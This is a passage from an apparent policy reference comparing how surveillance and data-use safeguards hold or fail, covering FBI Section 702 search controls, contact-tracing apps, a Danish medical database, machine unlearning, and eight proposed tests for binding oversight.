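Court rulings and expiry dates differ most in their timing. An expiry date is public from the start, but nobody knows in advance whether anyone will sue or when a court will rule. The table compares two court rulings with two expiry dates.

| Data regime | What limited it | Delay | Data already collected | Did the practice return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU retention directive | Court of Justice, 2014 | Nearly eight years after the first lawsuit | No EU-wide order to delete | It continued under national laws in most states |
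| German retention law | Constitutional Court, 2010 | About two years after the law took effect | Court ordered companies to delete it | No, though the cabinet has a bill on IP addresses |
| NSA bulk phone records | Expiry date and new act, 2015 | Six months after the expiry date | Analysts lost access, but the NSA kept records for lawsuits | Not in bulk |
| Section 702 | Expiry date, 2026 | At least 11 months after the April deadline | Agencies keep it under their usual time limits | It never stopped |

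The German court had the quickest and most complete effect. It ruled directly on a national law and explicitly ordered deletion, as Slovenia's Constitutional Court did in 2014. The EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive but left national laws standing. Neither court rulings nor expiry dates automatically led to deletion.

The expiry date helped end the NSA's phone-record program, but Snowden's leak and the appeals court's ruling had already put Congress under pressure. Section 702 also had an expiry date, but there was no comparable shock, and most members of Congress wanted some version of the program to continue.

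When phone companies no longer have to retain records, their databases empty within a couple of years, unless they have a business reason to keep the data. Police keep the copies they have already taken. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland's retention law in a case brought by Graham Dwyer, whose murder trial had included phone location data kept under that law as evidence. Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024.

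## Limits built into the system: defaults, deletion and data never collected

After a court bans a practice, officials can keep the data and wait for a new law. A new law cannot give them access to data they deleted or never collected.

One reason to prefer limits built into a system over limits on paper is that a paper limit needs someone to catch the officer who opens a file against the rules. A software setting can add a step before the file opens, and no one can open a file that the system never stored. But whoever runs the system can usually change the setting, so a built-in limit needs protection too.

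### The FBI reverses a default

Until mid-2021, FBI employees who searched the bureau's main databases also searched messages collected under Section 702, unless they chose to leave them out. The FBI had set this default to make staff less likely to miss signs of an attack. In an October 2025 review, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that, as a result, many staff broke the search rules without knowing that they were searching Section 702 data.

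Justice Department leaders ordered the FBI to reverse the default, and it did so in one database in June 2021 and in the other that August. Staff now have to choose to include the data. If they don't, they see a reminder that they are leaving it out. The surveillance court compared the next three months with a similar period earlier that year and found a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans, with no apparent explanation other than the new default.

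The FBI already had a rule against these searches and had issued new guidance and training in 2019. The default worked where those measures had failed because most of the people it affected had not broken the rule on purpose.

### Written reasons and lawyers' approval

Some staff searched the data on purpose but without good reason. To address this, the FBI added steps to the software, often after the court or the Justice Department's lawyers found that an earlier step had not worked.

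| Date | What the FBI required | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A reason before opening the results of a search for an American, usually picked from a menu | The court found that the FBI kept too little record of its reasons |
| June 2021 | A lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches | One bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches |
| Fall 2021 | A reason in the employee's own words | The court doubted that menu choices explained anything |
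| September 2023 | The reason before the search runs, and a lawyer's approval for every batch | Some staff had opened results without entering a reason |
| April 2024 | A lawyer's approval for every search for an American, except in emergencies | Congress required approval by a supervisor or lawyer |

The rule requiring approval for batches had the clearest effect. Justice Department lawyers traced tens of thousands of improper searches made between 2019 and 2021 to batches. Since September 2023 they have found only two searches in a batch that failed the legal standard. But staff almost stopped using batches, running 153 between March and November 2022 and only two in the nine months from September 2023. The rule therefore probably worked partly by discouraging staff from using batches.

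For single searches, the software prompts staff for the lawyer's name and the date of approval, but the approval form is in a separate system, and the search system is too old for the FBI to combine the two. Staff ran 49 searches for Americans without the required approval in the first year, 23 of them in the first two months. In an earlier case, an employee labeled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner to avoid writing a reason.

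### What the Inspector General could establish

Congress ordered the Inspector General's review in the 2024 act that renewed Section 702. The Inspector General's staff read court opinions, audits and internal messages, and interviewed 26 people. They relied on Justice Department lawyers' reviews of individual searches instead of judging the searches themselves.

Those lawyers found that about 9.4% of the searches they reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard, 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the 2024 act. In that last year, they reviewed 9,089 searches marked as being for Americans and found that 68 failed. Of these, only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them, 13 lacked a limit such as a date range or type of case, and 37 contained typing errors, which a lawyer's approval beforehand cannot prevent.

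The review credits the new default with a "major impact" on the number of improper searches, and also credits the approvals, written reasons, training, penalties and outside oversight. It does not estimate how much each contributed, because the FBI introduced so many changes in a few years. The percentages are not fully comparable, since the lawyers sampled searches before 2024 and then reviewed every search marked as being for an American. The percentages also leave out unrecorded searches, such as those run with the filter tool.

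The Inspector General could study only one year, from April 20, 2024, to April 20, 2025, and declined to conclude that the problems were over. One reason for caution was short staffing at the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which the Justice Department authorized in 2020 to check the bureau's compliance. The office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts empty. A hiring freeze in January 2025 held up candidates for some of those posts. The FBI then abolished the post of the office's head, who resigned. The contract that supplied the three contractors was due to end in 2026.

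The Inspector General therefore wanted Justice Department lawyers, who work outside the FBI, to keep reviewing every search for an American. Congress had required these reviews only until April 20, 2026, at the latest.

The default itself has more protection. In 2024 Congress wrote it into Section 702, although the FBI may use other controls reasonably expected to prevent accidental searches. Since Section 702 lapsed, the requirement has depended on the court's approval of the program. *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that some members of Congress expect a legal challenge to running the program on that approval alone. The FBI also plans to replace its main search system, and the engineers who build the new one will have to set the default and the prompts again.

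### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020, and later handed out small tokens that did the same job. Devices near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth. Each device stored the codes in encrypted form, deleted them after 25 days and did not record the user's location, according to the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021). According to an infographic from Smart Nation, the government's digital program, codes reached a government server only when the user sent them, and only authorized officers could decrypt them.

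Balakrishnan had promised in June 2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* suggests that this promise may have helped persuade people to join. On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) already let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, Balakrishnan told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Malay Mail (2021) reported that the police had by then used the data once, in a murder investigation.

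The police could order someone to hand over a phone or token, and the government could read what was on it. A registration list on the government's server connected the codes to people. In *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021), Balakrishnan explained that once the government deleted someone's registration, nobody could decrypt the data that person's device had exchanged with others. Keeping the contact records on phones therefore protected people less than it seemed to, because the government still held the list.

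The disclosure came just after a surge in users. Participation rose from around 50% of residents to the government's 70% target in about two weeks, reaching it on December 21, according to the opposition leader Pritam Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. The government was handing out tokens at the time, so the promise cannot explain the whole rise. People could leave the program, but the government kept any data they had already sent it as close contacts.

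The government admitted its error on January 8. In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office promised a law that would limit police use of the data to seven categories of serious offenses, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. It argued that denying the police any access to the data would not be in the public interest. Balakrishnan had also pointed out that the police could already obtain phone and bank records.

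The government introduced the bill on February 1 under an urgent procedure, according to the digital ministry's online notice, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021). Under the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2021), the limits also covered data collected before the law took effect. The law gave people more protection than they had in December, but less than the government had promised in June.

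Singapore's health ministry deleted the identifiable contact data on its servers in February 2023, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung* (2023). But the government kept names and mobile numbers in case it needed to restart the system, as gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic* explains. A year later it deleted those too and dismantled the servers. The one exception, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), is data from a May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an outside check because the public had only the government's word that the rest was gone.

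Australia built its app, COVIDSafe, on Singapore's technology but passed a law to protect the data in May 2020, soon after launch. The *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* made it a crime to use the data for unauthorized purposes or to require anyone to use the app, and set rules for deletion. It made no exception for police investigating ordinary crimes. Even so, Australia's intelligence watchdog reported later that year that spy agencies had accidentally picked up some of the app's data while lawfully collecting other data. The watchdog found no evidence that they had decrypted it.

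### Contacts that stayed on phones

Apple and Google released a different design in May 2020, and health authorities in many countries built apps on it. Each phone made a new random key every day and used it to generate short codes, which it broadcast by Bluetooth and changed every 10 to 20 minutes. It also stored the codes it received from other phones for 14 days. Users who tested positive could agree to publish their daily keys. Other phones downloaded those keys, generated the same codes from them and alerted their users if any matched a code stored on the phone.

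The health authority's server therefore had keys from infected people but no list of whom they had met, so a police order to the authority could not produce one. In principle, an investigator with full access to two phones might work out whether they had been close together in the past two weeks, but that is much harder than searching a central database.

Germany had both kinds of system. Its official warning app used the Apple–Google design, while many restaurants and bars used a private check-in app called Luca, whose records local health offices could decrypt. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's death after a fall outside a restaurant obtained other guests' details through the health office and contacted 21 possible witnesses. German law allowed the use of this data only for tracing infections, and prosecutors later apologized. The health office could not have handed over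 a guest list from the warning app, because the app had none.

Because of this protection, public health workers could not call the people whom the app had alerted, check whether they stayed at home or reconstruct how an outbreak had spread. Singapore's government rejected the Apple–Google system partly for that reason. In England and Wales, where the app used the Apple–Google design, Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2021 that it had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020. About 6% of the people it alerted went on to develop symptoms and test positive, a rate similar to that among contacts found by human tracers. The app was therefore useful without a central list, though the estimates depend on comparisons and models, and they do not measure how many more infections human tracers could have prevented with such a list.

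Apple and Google also controlled which apps could use their system. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to share the places where they had checked in. The companies thus enforced a privacy limit against an elected government, but they had written that limit themselves and could have changed it.

### The Danish doctors' database

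Denmark's general-practice database, DAMD, began as a way to help family doctors better treat chronic illnesses such as diabetes. Software on the doctors' computers copied patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and test results into it. The health authorities had approved data collection for a few chronic illnesses, but over time the software collected much more, including diagnoses of psychiatric and sexual problems. Aaen and Agger Nielsen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, trace the project from 2003 to its collapse in 2015. They use the term "stakeholder creep" alongside function creep, because high expectations kept drawing in more groups as well as more features until the project failed.

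Doctors and journalists exposed the problem in 2014. The health authorities then concluded that much of the data collection had no legal basis, and the collection stopped. The National Archives wanted to preserve the records, but doctors and patients objected to keeping confidential information that the database should never have held, and politicians agreed. In 2015 the Region of Southern Denmark, which was legally responsible for the database, deleted it.

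Because of the deletion, doctors lost the reports that had helped them compare their care of diabetic patients with that of other practices. Nothing in the software had enforced the original limit. The project ended because the approval listed particular illnesses and because doctors, who supplied the data and owed their patients confidentiality, complained. It also helped that one public body was responsible for the database and could delete it.

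### Can a trained model keep to a purpose?

If someone had trained an AI model on the Danish records, deleting the database would have left the model intact. Training slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, for each example, so a patient's record isn't in one place where an engineer could delete it. A company could also take a model that finds tumors in chest scans and adapt it to predict which patients will be expensive to insure.

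Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, conclude that purpose limitation is workable, although some scholars think it will have to go because so much innovation depends on reusing data. Some reuse is valuable, such as using recordings from voice-controlled devices to detect illness. But Biega and Finck cite studies in which adding more data brought diminishing improvements, and others in which recommendation systems worked well with only recent data. They also identify practical obstacles, including weak enforcement and the high cost of removing personal data from a trained model. Purpose limitation can also conflict with fairness, since an auditor needs to know applicants' sex and race to test a hiring tool for bias.

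A data body could label each record with its permitted uses and have the training software reject records without the right label. This would enforce the limits on use when data enters the model, provided the labels are narrow.

Removing data later is harder. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one person's data means retraining one model, or about 5% of the work of retraining them all. But if 50 people chosen at random withdraw, about 18 of the 20 models will need retraining on average, which removes most of the saving. A data pool could avoid this by giving each hospital its own part, so that a hospital could withdraw while affecting only one small model. Splitting the data usually makes the combined system less accurate,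 however, because each model learns from less data.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. A data owner trains a separate module on its data without sharing that data, and an operator can run the model with or without the module. The owner can withdraw the data's influence by having the operator switch the module off, but an operator that still has a copy can switch it on again.

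Methods that need less computing try to make a finished model forget something by adjusting its weights slightly. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). On average, models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% after the models were compressed by rounding their weights, a routine step that reduces the computing needed to run them. The adjustments were so small that the weights often rounded to the same values they would have had without the treatment. An inspector who tested only the uncompressed model would have greatly overestimated how well the deletion had worked.

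A regulator can also order a company to delete the whole model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company. The agency alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from them. Such an order works best while the company has the only copies, because it cannot delete copies of a model's weights that it has already published or given to customers.

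## Eight tests for telling a binding safeguard from a declared one

One public body had the power to delete the Danish doctors' database, and it did. Australia listed the agencies that could access phone records, but more than 100 other bodies could still ask for the same records under a different law. Cases like these suggest questions anyone can ask about a new data system before relying on its declared safeguards. The eight tests below are this reference's own synthesis of the cases in earlier sections. No court or regulator has adopted them, and the thresholds are matters of judgment.

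Each test comes with a document to ask for, because operators tend to describe their safeguards more generously than the charter does. If the operator won't produce the document, the system fails that test. Secrecy is sometimes justified, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. EPIC, which is suing for the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion on Section 702, argues that the program can continue only because of the court's order, which the public can't read.

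| Test | Document to ask for | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scope:** do the limits cover every route to the data? | A list of every law and contract under which anyone can get the data | The limits follow the data, whoever asks | Some bodies or tools fall outside them | A general legal power or a new owner gets around them |
| **Change:** who can widen the purpose, and can they legalize data already held? | The amendment clause and the deletion schedule | It takes more than an ordinary law, and the operator must delete unlawful data in the meantime | It takes an ordinary law | The operator or its ministry can do it |
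| **Sight:** can the overseer inspect logs and tools the operator has not declared? | The access clause and the latest inspection report | The overseer chooses what to examine inside the system | The overseer works from records that the operator supplies | The overseer sees only the operator's conclusions, or nothing |
| **Independence:** who appoints, pays and removes the overseers, and what happens without a quorum? | The charter and the budget | The operator controls none of this, and vacancies do not free it from oversight | The operator or its ministry controls part of it | The operator controls most of it |
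| **Stopping power:** can the overseer halt a use or order deletion? | The clause on the effect of its decisions | It can do so itself | It can take the matter to someone who can | It can only advise |
| **Consequence:** what has a breach cost anyone? | A register of penalties and lost access | The operator lost more than it gained | Staff faced discipline, or the operator lost a use of the data | Nothing |
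| **Standing:** can affected people find out and sue? | The notification rule and a list of cases people have brought | People learn of the use, and a court will hear them | People have to guess, but someone will rule on a complaint | People cannot find out, and nobody will rule on a suspicion |
| **Record:** has the overseer ever refused anything? | Its decisions, and what happened after each refusal | Refusals that held | Objections or conditions, but no refusal that held | None |

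### Scope and change

The scope test comes from section 280, which let Australian councils get phone records without being on the list. The 1996 immigration law may turn out to do the same for Social Security files. In both cases the way around the limit was in a law that the people who wrote the limit did not control, so it can't be found in the operator's own rules. The operator's lawyers have to go through other statutes and list every power that could be used to get the data.

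International data sharing is an easily overlooked way around a safeguard. In 2017, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights report *Surveillance by intelligence services* reported that 17 of the 28 member states did not require any oversight of their intelligence services' cooperation with foreign services, and that others limited that oversight. A service in one of those countries might receive data from a partner that it would have needed approval to collect at home.

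Few systems pass the scope test, because legislatures seldom let one law restrict all the others. Australia's law on its COVIDSafe app came close, because it made no exception for ordinary police work.

Aadhaar is the main case behind the change test, because after the 2018 judgment the power to admit private firms passed from Parliament to a ministry. A limit earns partial credit if lifting it requires an ordinary law, because a public vote at least makes the new use known.

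The question about data already held comes from the Europol case. The EU's data protection supervisor gave the agency a year to deal with its old datasets, but new legislation that could cover them took effect after about six months. If the deadline had been three months, Europol would have had to erase the data before the new law took effect, unless a court had suspended the order. The deletion schedule is therefore worth reading alongside the amendment clause, because a retroactive law cannot restore erased data.

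### Sight and independence

Justice Department lawyers reviewed FBI searches using logs that the FBI sent them, and for some time they did not know about a filter tool that ran searches without logging them. A safeguard would only partly pass the test of sight if its overseer could read only the operator's records.

Some overseers have even less access. According to FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), an update of the earlier study, Hungary's data protection authority checked the intelligence services by sending questions to the minister responsible for them and relying on the answers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that this arrangement violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

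Overseers with legal access may still be unable to follow what happens to the data. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019), by the Berlin think tank interface, found that oversight bodies often lack digital trails linking an approval to the later use of the data. It proposed a digital record of every warrant, which would also help judges notice when agencies paste the same justification into multiple applications.

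Even auditors with good access can miss deception by the operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from audits in other industries that they have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It advises designers of AI audits either to say openly that their audits will not catch some kinds of deception or to build in unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties for misleading the auditor.

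The independence test combines four questions because an operator needs only one kind of power over its reviewers to compromise their independence. DeepMind appointed, paid and could dismiss its reviewers. The US president needed the Senate's consent to appoint members of PCLOB, the government's privacy board, but removed three of them by email. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes Judge Reggie Walton's warning that this removal power would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. An appeals court has since suspended Walton's ruling that the firings were illegal.

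*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in many fields to inform the design of AI audits. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The evidence for forcing auditors to rotate is mixed, because an auditor who has known a firm for years also understands it better.

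A board can also be empty without anyone having been fired. A Czech law in force from 2018 created an oversight body for the country's intelligence services. FRA found in 2023 that the body had still not started work because so few people met the conditions for membership, which included a top-secret clearance, no connection to the services and an age over 40. Parliament had relaxed some of the conditions in 2022.

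The charter should therefore say what happens while seats are vacant. The operator gains from every vacancy if it can carry on as before, but it has a reason to want the seats filled if it cannot start any new use until the board has a quorum.

### Stopping power and consequence

The verbs in a charter usually determine whether an overseer can stop an operator. An operator that "may not proceed without approval" has to stop, but one that only has to "consider" or "respond to" an opinion can ignore it, as the New South Wales police did with the ombudsman's recommendations.

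Governments appear more willing to give overseers access to data than the power to stop anything. FRA found that all member states gave at least one oversight body full access to the relevant data. Of the five with detailed laws on bulk surveillance, only three gave overseers some form of binding power.

Even oversight bodies with real power differ a good deal in what they can do. Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman can halt a surveillance technique that a court has authorized and send the matter back to that court. Denmark's oversight board can order the intelligence services to delete data they processed illegally. In Bulgaria, a special parliamentary committee oversees the use of retained phone records but cannot order anyone to destroy them. FRA notes that in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights cited this limit as one reason the Bulgarian system did not protect people effectively.

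Consequence is a separate test because an order can stop a use without deterring the next breach. Facebook paid $5 billion, a serious sum even for that company, but only after seven years under an order that had not changed its conduct enough. India's penalties for misusing Aadhaar have a different weakness, since only the authority that runs the system can start proceedings.

The maximum fine is a poor measure of deterrence without the chance of being caught. New York City found one case of noncompliance with its hiring-software law where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Suppose the city catches one violation in 17 and always imposes its highest fine of $1,500. The expected fine per violation is then about $88, almost certainly less than the price of an independent audit. The document to request is therefore a list of penalties paid, preferably with dates.

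### Standing and record

The standing test is whether people in a dataset can learn that its use has harmed them and challenge it. The League of Women Voters could challenge the voter-citizenship system because some of its members lost their registrations, which made the harm visible. Australians whose phone records the police obtain never learn of it, so they have no such opening.

The European Court of Human Rights has partly solved the problem by letting people claim to be victims because a law on secret surveillance exists, without proof that anyone watched them. Few people complain, however. Experts told FRA for its 2017 study that about 10 to 20 complaints a year were typical. Belgium's intelligence review committee received 72 in 2021 and dismissed 23 as plainly unfounded and another 28 as outside its remit. Finland's ombudsman received no individual complaints in its first three years,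 but it did receive more than 50 requests to investigate. After investigating, the ombudsman may tell the person who asked only that an investigation took place.

Police and intelligence services have a fair objection to telling people more, since a suspect who knows about the surveillance will change phones. They can often tell people after a case closes, but FRA found that every member state restricts notification or access to files. A secret system may be able to earn only a partial score. The services' objection does not apply to a pool of hospital scans, because no investigation suffers if patients can look up who has used their data.

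The record test depends on evidence of conduct, whereas most of the others can be answered from the rules. Britain's approval office refuses some police requests, but a low count of refusals is hard to interpret, there and in other countries. France's surveillance commission attributes its low number of negative opinions to the intelligence services' good understanding of the law. That could well be true, but a lenient commission would also issue few negative opinions.

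A body that has only just started work has no record yet, so it is fairer to mark it untested than failed, as long as nobody mistakes "untested" for a pass.

### Scoring eight earlier cases

The table scores eight cases from earlier sections on each test, with 2 for a pass, 1 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail. The scores describe each safeguard just before the dispute that decided whether it held, so Aadhaar's limits appear as the Supreme Court left them in 2018, and "record" counts only decisions made before that dispute. The British office has had no such dispute, so its scores are for late 2026. The table omits the voter-citizenship system because the courts have not ruled on the merits.

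| | British approval office | German retention ruling | Danish doctors' database | Aadhaar judgment | FBI search rules | Europol deletion order | Australian access list | DeepMind panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Did the limit hold?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, late | In part | In part | No | No | No |
| Scope | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
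| Sight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Independence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stopping power | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Consequence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Record | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The German Constitutional Court passes on record because it had struck down parts of a census law in 1983. The British office gets only 1 for independence because the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, funds it. Denmark gets 1 for scope because the National Archives had a claim to the records that the original approval did not cover. Australia gets 2 for independence because its ombudsman is independent, although the ombudsman had no authority over the councils.

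The tests differ in how well they separate the three limits that held from the three that did not. Each group can score at most 6 on a test. The gap is largest on stopping power, where the limits that held scored 6 and the others 2. On the record test, the scores were 4 and 1. The limits that held scored two points higher on each of scope, standing and consequence, and one point higher on change. The groups tied on independence, and the limits that failed did better on the sight test, 3 to 2.

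Independence and sight matter. The DeepMind panel lacked independence, and the company closed it when the health unit moved to Google. Because of limited sight, nobody can say how many Americans the FBI searched for in 2024. But the European supervisor had full access to Europol and complete independence from it, and still lost. Independence and sight seem to help an overseer reach the right decision, but something else has to make that decision binding.

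Adding up the columns would also mislead. The Europol order scores 11 out of 16 and legislators undid it within months, whereas the British office scores 10 and still turns down police requests. This is probably because the British office refuses requests before the police have the records, whereas Europol already had the data when the European supervisor ordered its deletion, and could keep it while legislators passed a new law.

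The Danish database scores only 5 on these tests, yet it no longer exists. Its safeguards would have looked weak, and they were weak until the doctors who supplied the data intervened.

### How the tests compare with published criteria

Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk, University of Amsterdam researchers whose funding included a grant from Google, based *10 Standards for Oversight and Transparency of National Intelligence Services* (2016) mainly on European human rights judgments. They wanted oversight bodies to be independent, to cover every stage from collection to analysis, and to be able to end a measure and provide redress. They also wanted the overseers, the public and the people under surveillance to get information at a level of detail suited to each. These standards overlap with the tests for scope, sight, independence, stopping power and standing.

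Their fourth standard, that oversight should come before the measure, is not a separate test here, though the comparison between Britain and Europol suggests it could be. Only the British office would clearly pass, since the surveillance court approves the Section 702 program in advance but not the FBI's individual searches. None of the eight tests covers another of their standards, that somebody should argue against the intelligence service, if necessary a special advocate cleared to see secret material. An overseer who hears only the operator's side can be independent and still badly informed.

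FRA says an expert oversight body needs independence and enough power to carry out continuous control that is open to public scrutiny. It gives technical skill more weight than the eight tests do. In its interviews, overseers' limited expertise in information technology came up as one of the biggest challenges, and some said they had to rely on outside experts. The understaffing of the FBI's internal auditing office is a similar problem. Staffing could count as part of the independence test, since whoever sets the overseer's budget also decides how much it can examine.

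Raji and colleagues describe five design features of audits: how the target and scope are chosen, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access, professional standards, and what has to happen afterward. They warn that if a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces little follow-up, the result may be no different from an internal audit. Facebook's assessments under the 2012 order came close to this. Raji and colleagues regard lack of access as the biggest weakness in current AI auditing. They describe one workable compromise, in which the US standards institute NIST tests face recognition systems through an interface, without the companies handing over their models.

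Neither the ten standards nor the five features include a test of who can rewrite the rules or whether the overseer has ever refused anything. Both lists were written for lawmakers and regulators, who write the rules, so they understandably concentrate on good design. Someone deciding whether to hand over data also has to worry about what the next government might do.

Eskens and colleagues warn that better oversight cannot make up for unnecessary surveillance. Likewise, a data system could pass all eight tests and still be a bad idea.

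### What eight cases cannot show

With only eight cases, a test can match the outcomes by chance. Suppose a test has nothing to do with the outcome, and two of the six clear-cut cases fail it. The chance that both are among the three whose limits did not hold is one in five. If all eight tests behaved like this independently, the chance that at least one would match the outcome is about 83%. Stopping power shows exactly this pattern, so the table alone is weak evidence that it matters. The better argument is that an overseer who cannot stop a use depends on someone else to do it, and in the Australian and DeepMind cases nobody did.

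Hindsight is also a problem, because the same person chose the tests and scored the cases, knowing how each had ended. Another scorer could reasonably treat the Danish region as the operator, not an overseer, which would lower its score on stopping power to 1 and tie that test with the record test. A fairer trial would have several people score systems whose disputes are still undecided, then check the results some years later. The scorers would probably disagree often. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, though training and peer review made them more consistent.

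The cases are also a biased sample, since mission creep that a safeguard prevented usually leaves no trace. If a ministry drops a plan because its lawyer says it would never get past the board, there is no judgment, leak or newspaper story to study. This probably makes strong safeguards look rarer and less effective than they are. It also means that a system with no known scandals might have strong safeguards, or might get so little scrutiny that misuse goes unnoticed.

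Prevention occasionally shows up in the figures. For example, FBI staff almost stopped running batch searches once every batch needed a lawyer's approval. Researchers could look for more evidence of this kind by asking operators for records of applications they withdrew, projects they cancelled on legal advice, and requests that an overseer returned.

Finally, countries differ in ways that the table leaves out. Germany's Constitutional Court can strike down a law, while Britain's Parliament could pass the same law again. A charter copied from one country to another may therefore lose most of its force even if its wording stays the same.

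### Can weak safeguards harden over time?

Defenders of new and modest oversight bodies can reasonably reply that many strong safeguards started weak. Founders who must choose between a board with a veto and no board may choose no board, so a test that fails every advisory body would discourage useful first steps.

The history supports this argument. In 2017, France and the Netherlands were the two bulk-surveillance states whose overseers lacked binding powers, and both have since changed their systems. Eskens and colleagues had advised the Dutch government to revise its intelligence bill thoroughly because it did not meet several of their standards. That advice may or may not have made the difference, but the 2017 act created a commission that checks ministers' authorizations in advance. If the commission finds an authorization unlawful, the surveillance cannot go ahead.

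In France, the surveillance commission's negative opinions were only advisory until a 2021 reform. Now, if the prime minister wants to disregard one, the case automatically goes to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which makes the final decision.

Advice can have effects without any such change. FRA's interviews suggest that expert oversight helps intelligence services improve their internal safeguards. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Stanford Law School research team, argues that influence need not depend on formal binding authority. It points to funding conditions, purchasing standards, and rules that make agencies respond to recommendations. Its example is the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, whose recommendations are not binding but carry weight because agencies have to answer them. The study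 also notes that advisory committees are quick to set up. The Czech experience supports this point, since a body with demanding entry conditions did nothing for years.

Safeguards can also weaken. When EU states adapted their laws to the 2016 data protection reform, the data protection authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Lithuania lost the power to investigate complaints about intelligence services, although an expert body took over the work in Belgium and Lithuania. The authorities in Cyprus and Sweden gained powers. Over roughly the same period, the number of expert bodies overseeing intelligence services rose from 16 in 28 countries to 18 in 27. This mixed record gives little reason to expect a weak safeguard to strengthen with time.

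Safeguards usually became stronger because of outside pressure. In 2021, Germany created a council of senior judges to approve bulk surveillance of foreign communications, through an act that implemented the Constitutional Court's requirements. British police lost the power to approve their own requests for phone records after court rulings. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its order against Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The US National Commission on Forensic Science, which Astrachan and colleagues cite as a successful advisory body, was short-lived.

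Safeguards are also slow to strengthen, and the data can be copied in the meantime. By the time Facebook accepted stricter audits, Cambridge Analytica already had Facebook users' data, and no later order could get it back from everyone who had a copy. This is the main reason to score a safeguard on what it can do now. The score should count a clause that would strengthen the safeguard automatically, but not a founder's intention to strengthen it later, however sincere.

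The French referral is a good model for such a clause. A hospital network that isn't ready to give its data board a veto could let the director overrule the board only by sending the dispute to an outside arbitrator, and bar the new use until the arbitrator rules. The insurer that wants the scans would not get them in the meantime.

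## The tests applied to AI data bodies

The European Health Data Space has a detailed law but will not issue permits until 2029. The UK National Data Library has a working website but apparently no law of its own. Chatbot companies hold their users' conversations under rules they wrote themselves, and a court has already overridden one of those rules. For all three, most of the disputes that would show whether the safeguards bind have yet to happen.

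The scores at the end run from 0 to 2, as for the earlier cases, with a question mark where there is nothing to judge yet. The scores exclude general data protection law, which covers personal data in the European and British cases and Europeans' chats in the third. We left it out because a data protection regulator can order almost any organization to stop using personal data, whatever that organization has promised.

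### Europe's health records and their closed list of purposes

In February 2025, the European Union adopted Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space. One part helps doctors see the records of patients from other countries. The part relevant to AI covers "secondary use", which is mostly research, statistics and product development. Hospitals, disease registries and makers of medical devices and wellness apps will have to supply records on request, and a health data access body in each member state will decide who may use them.

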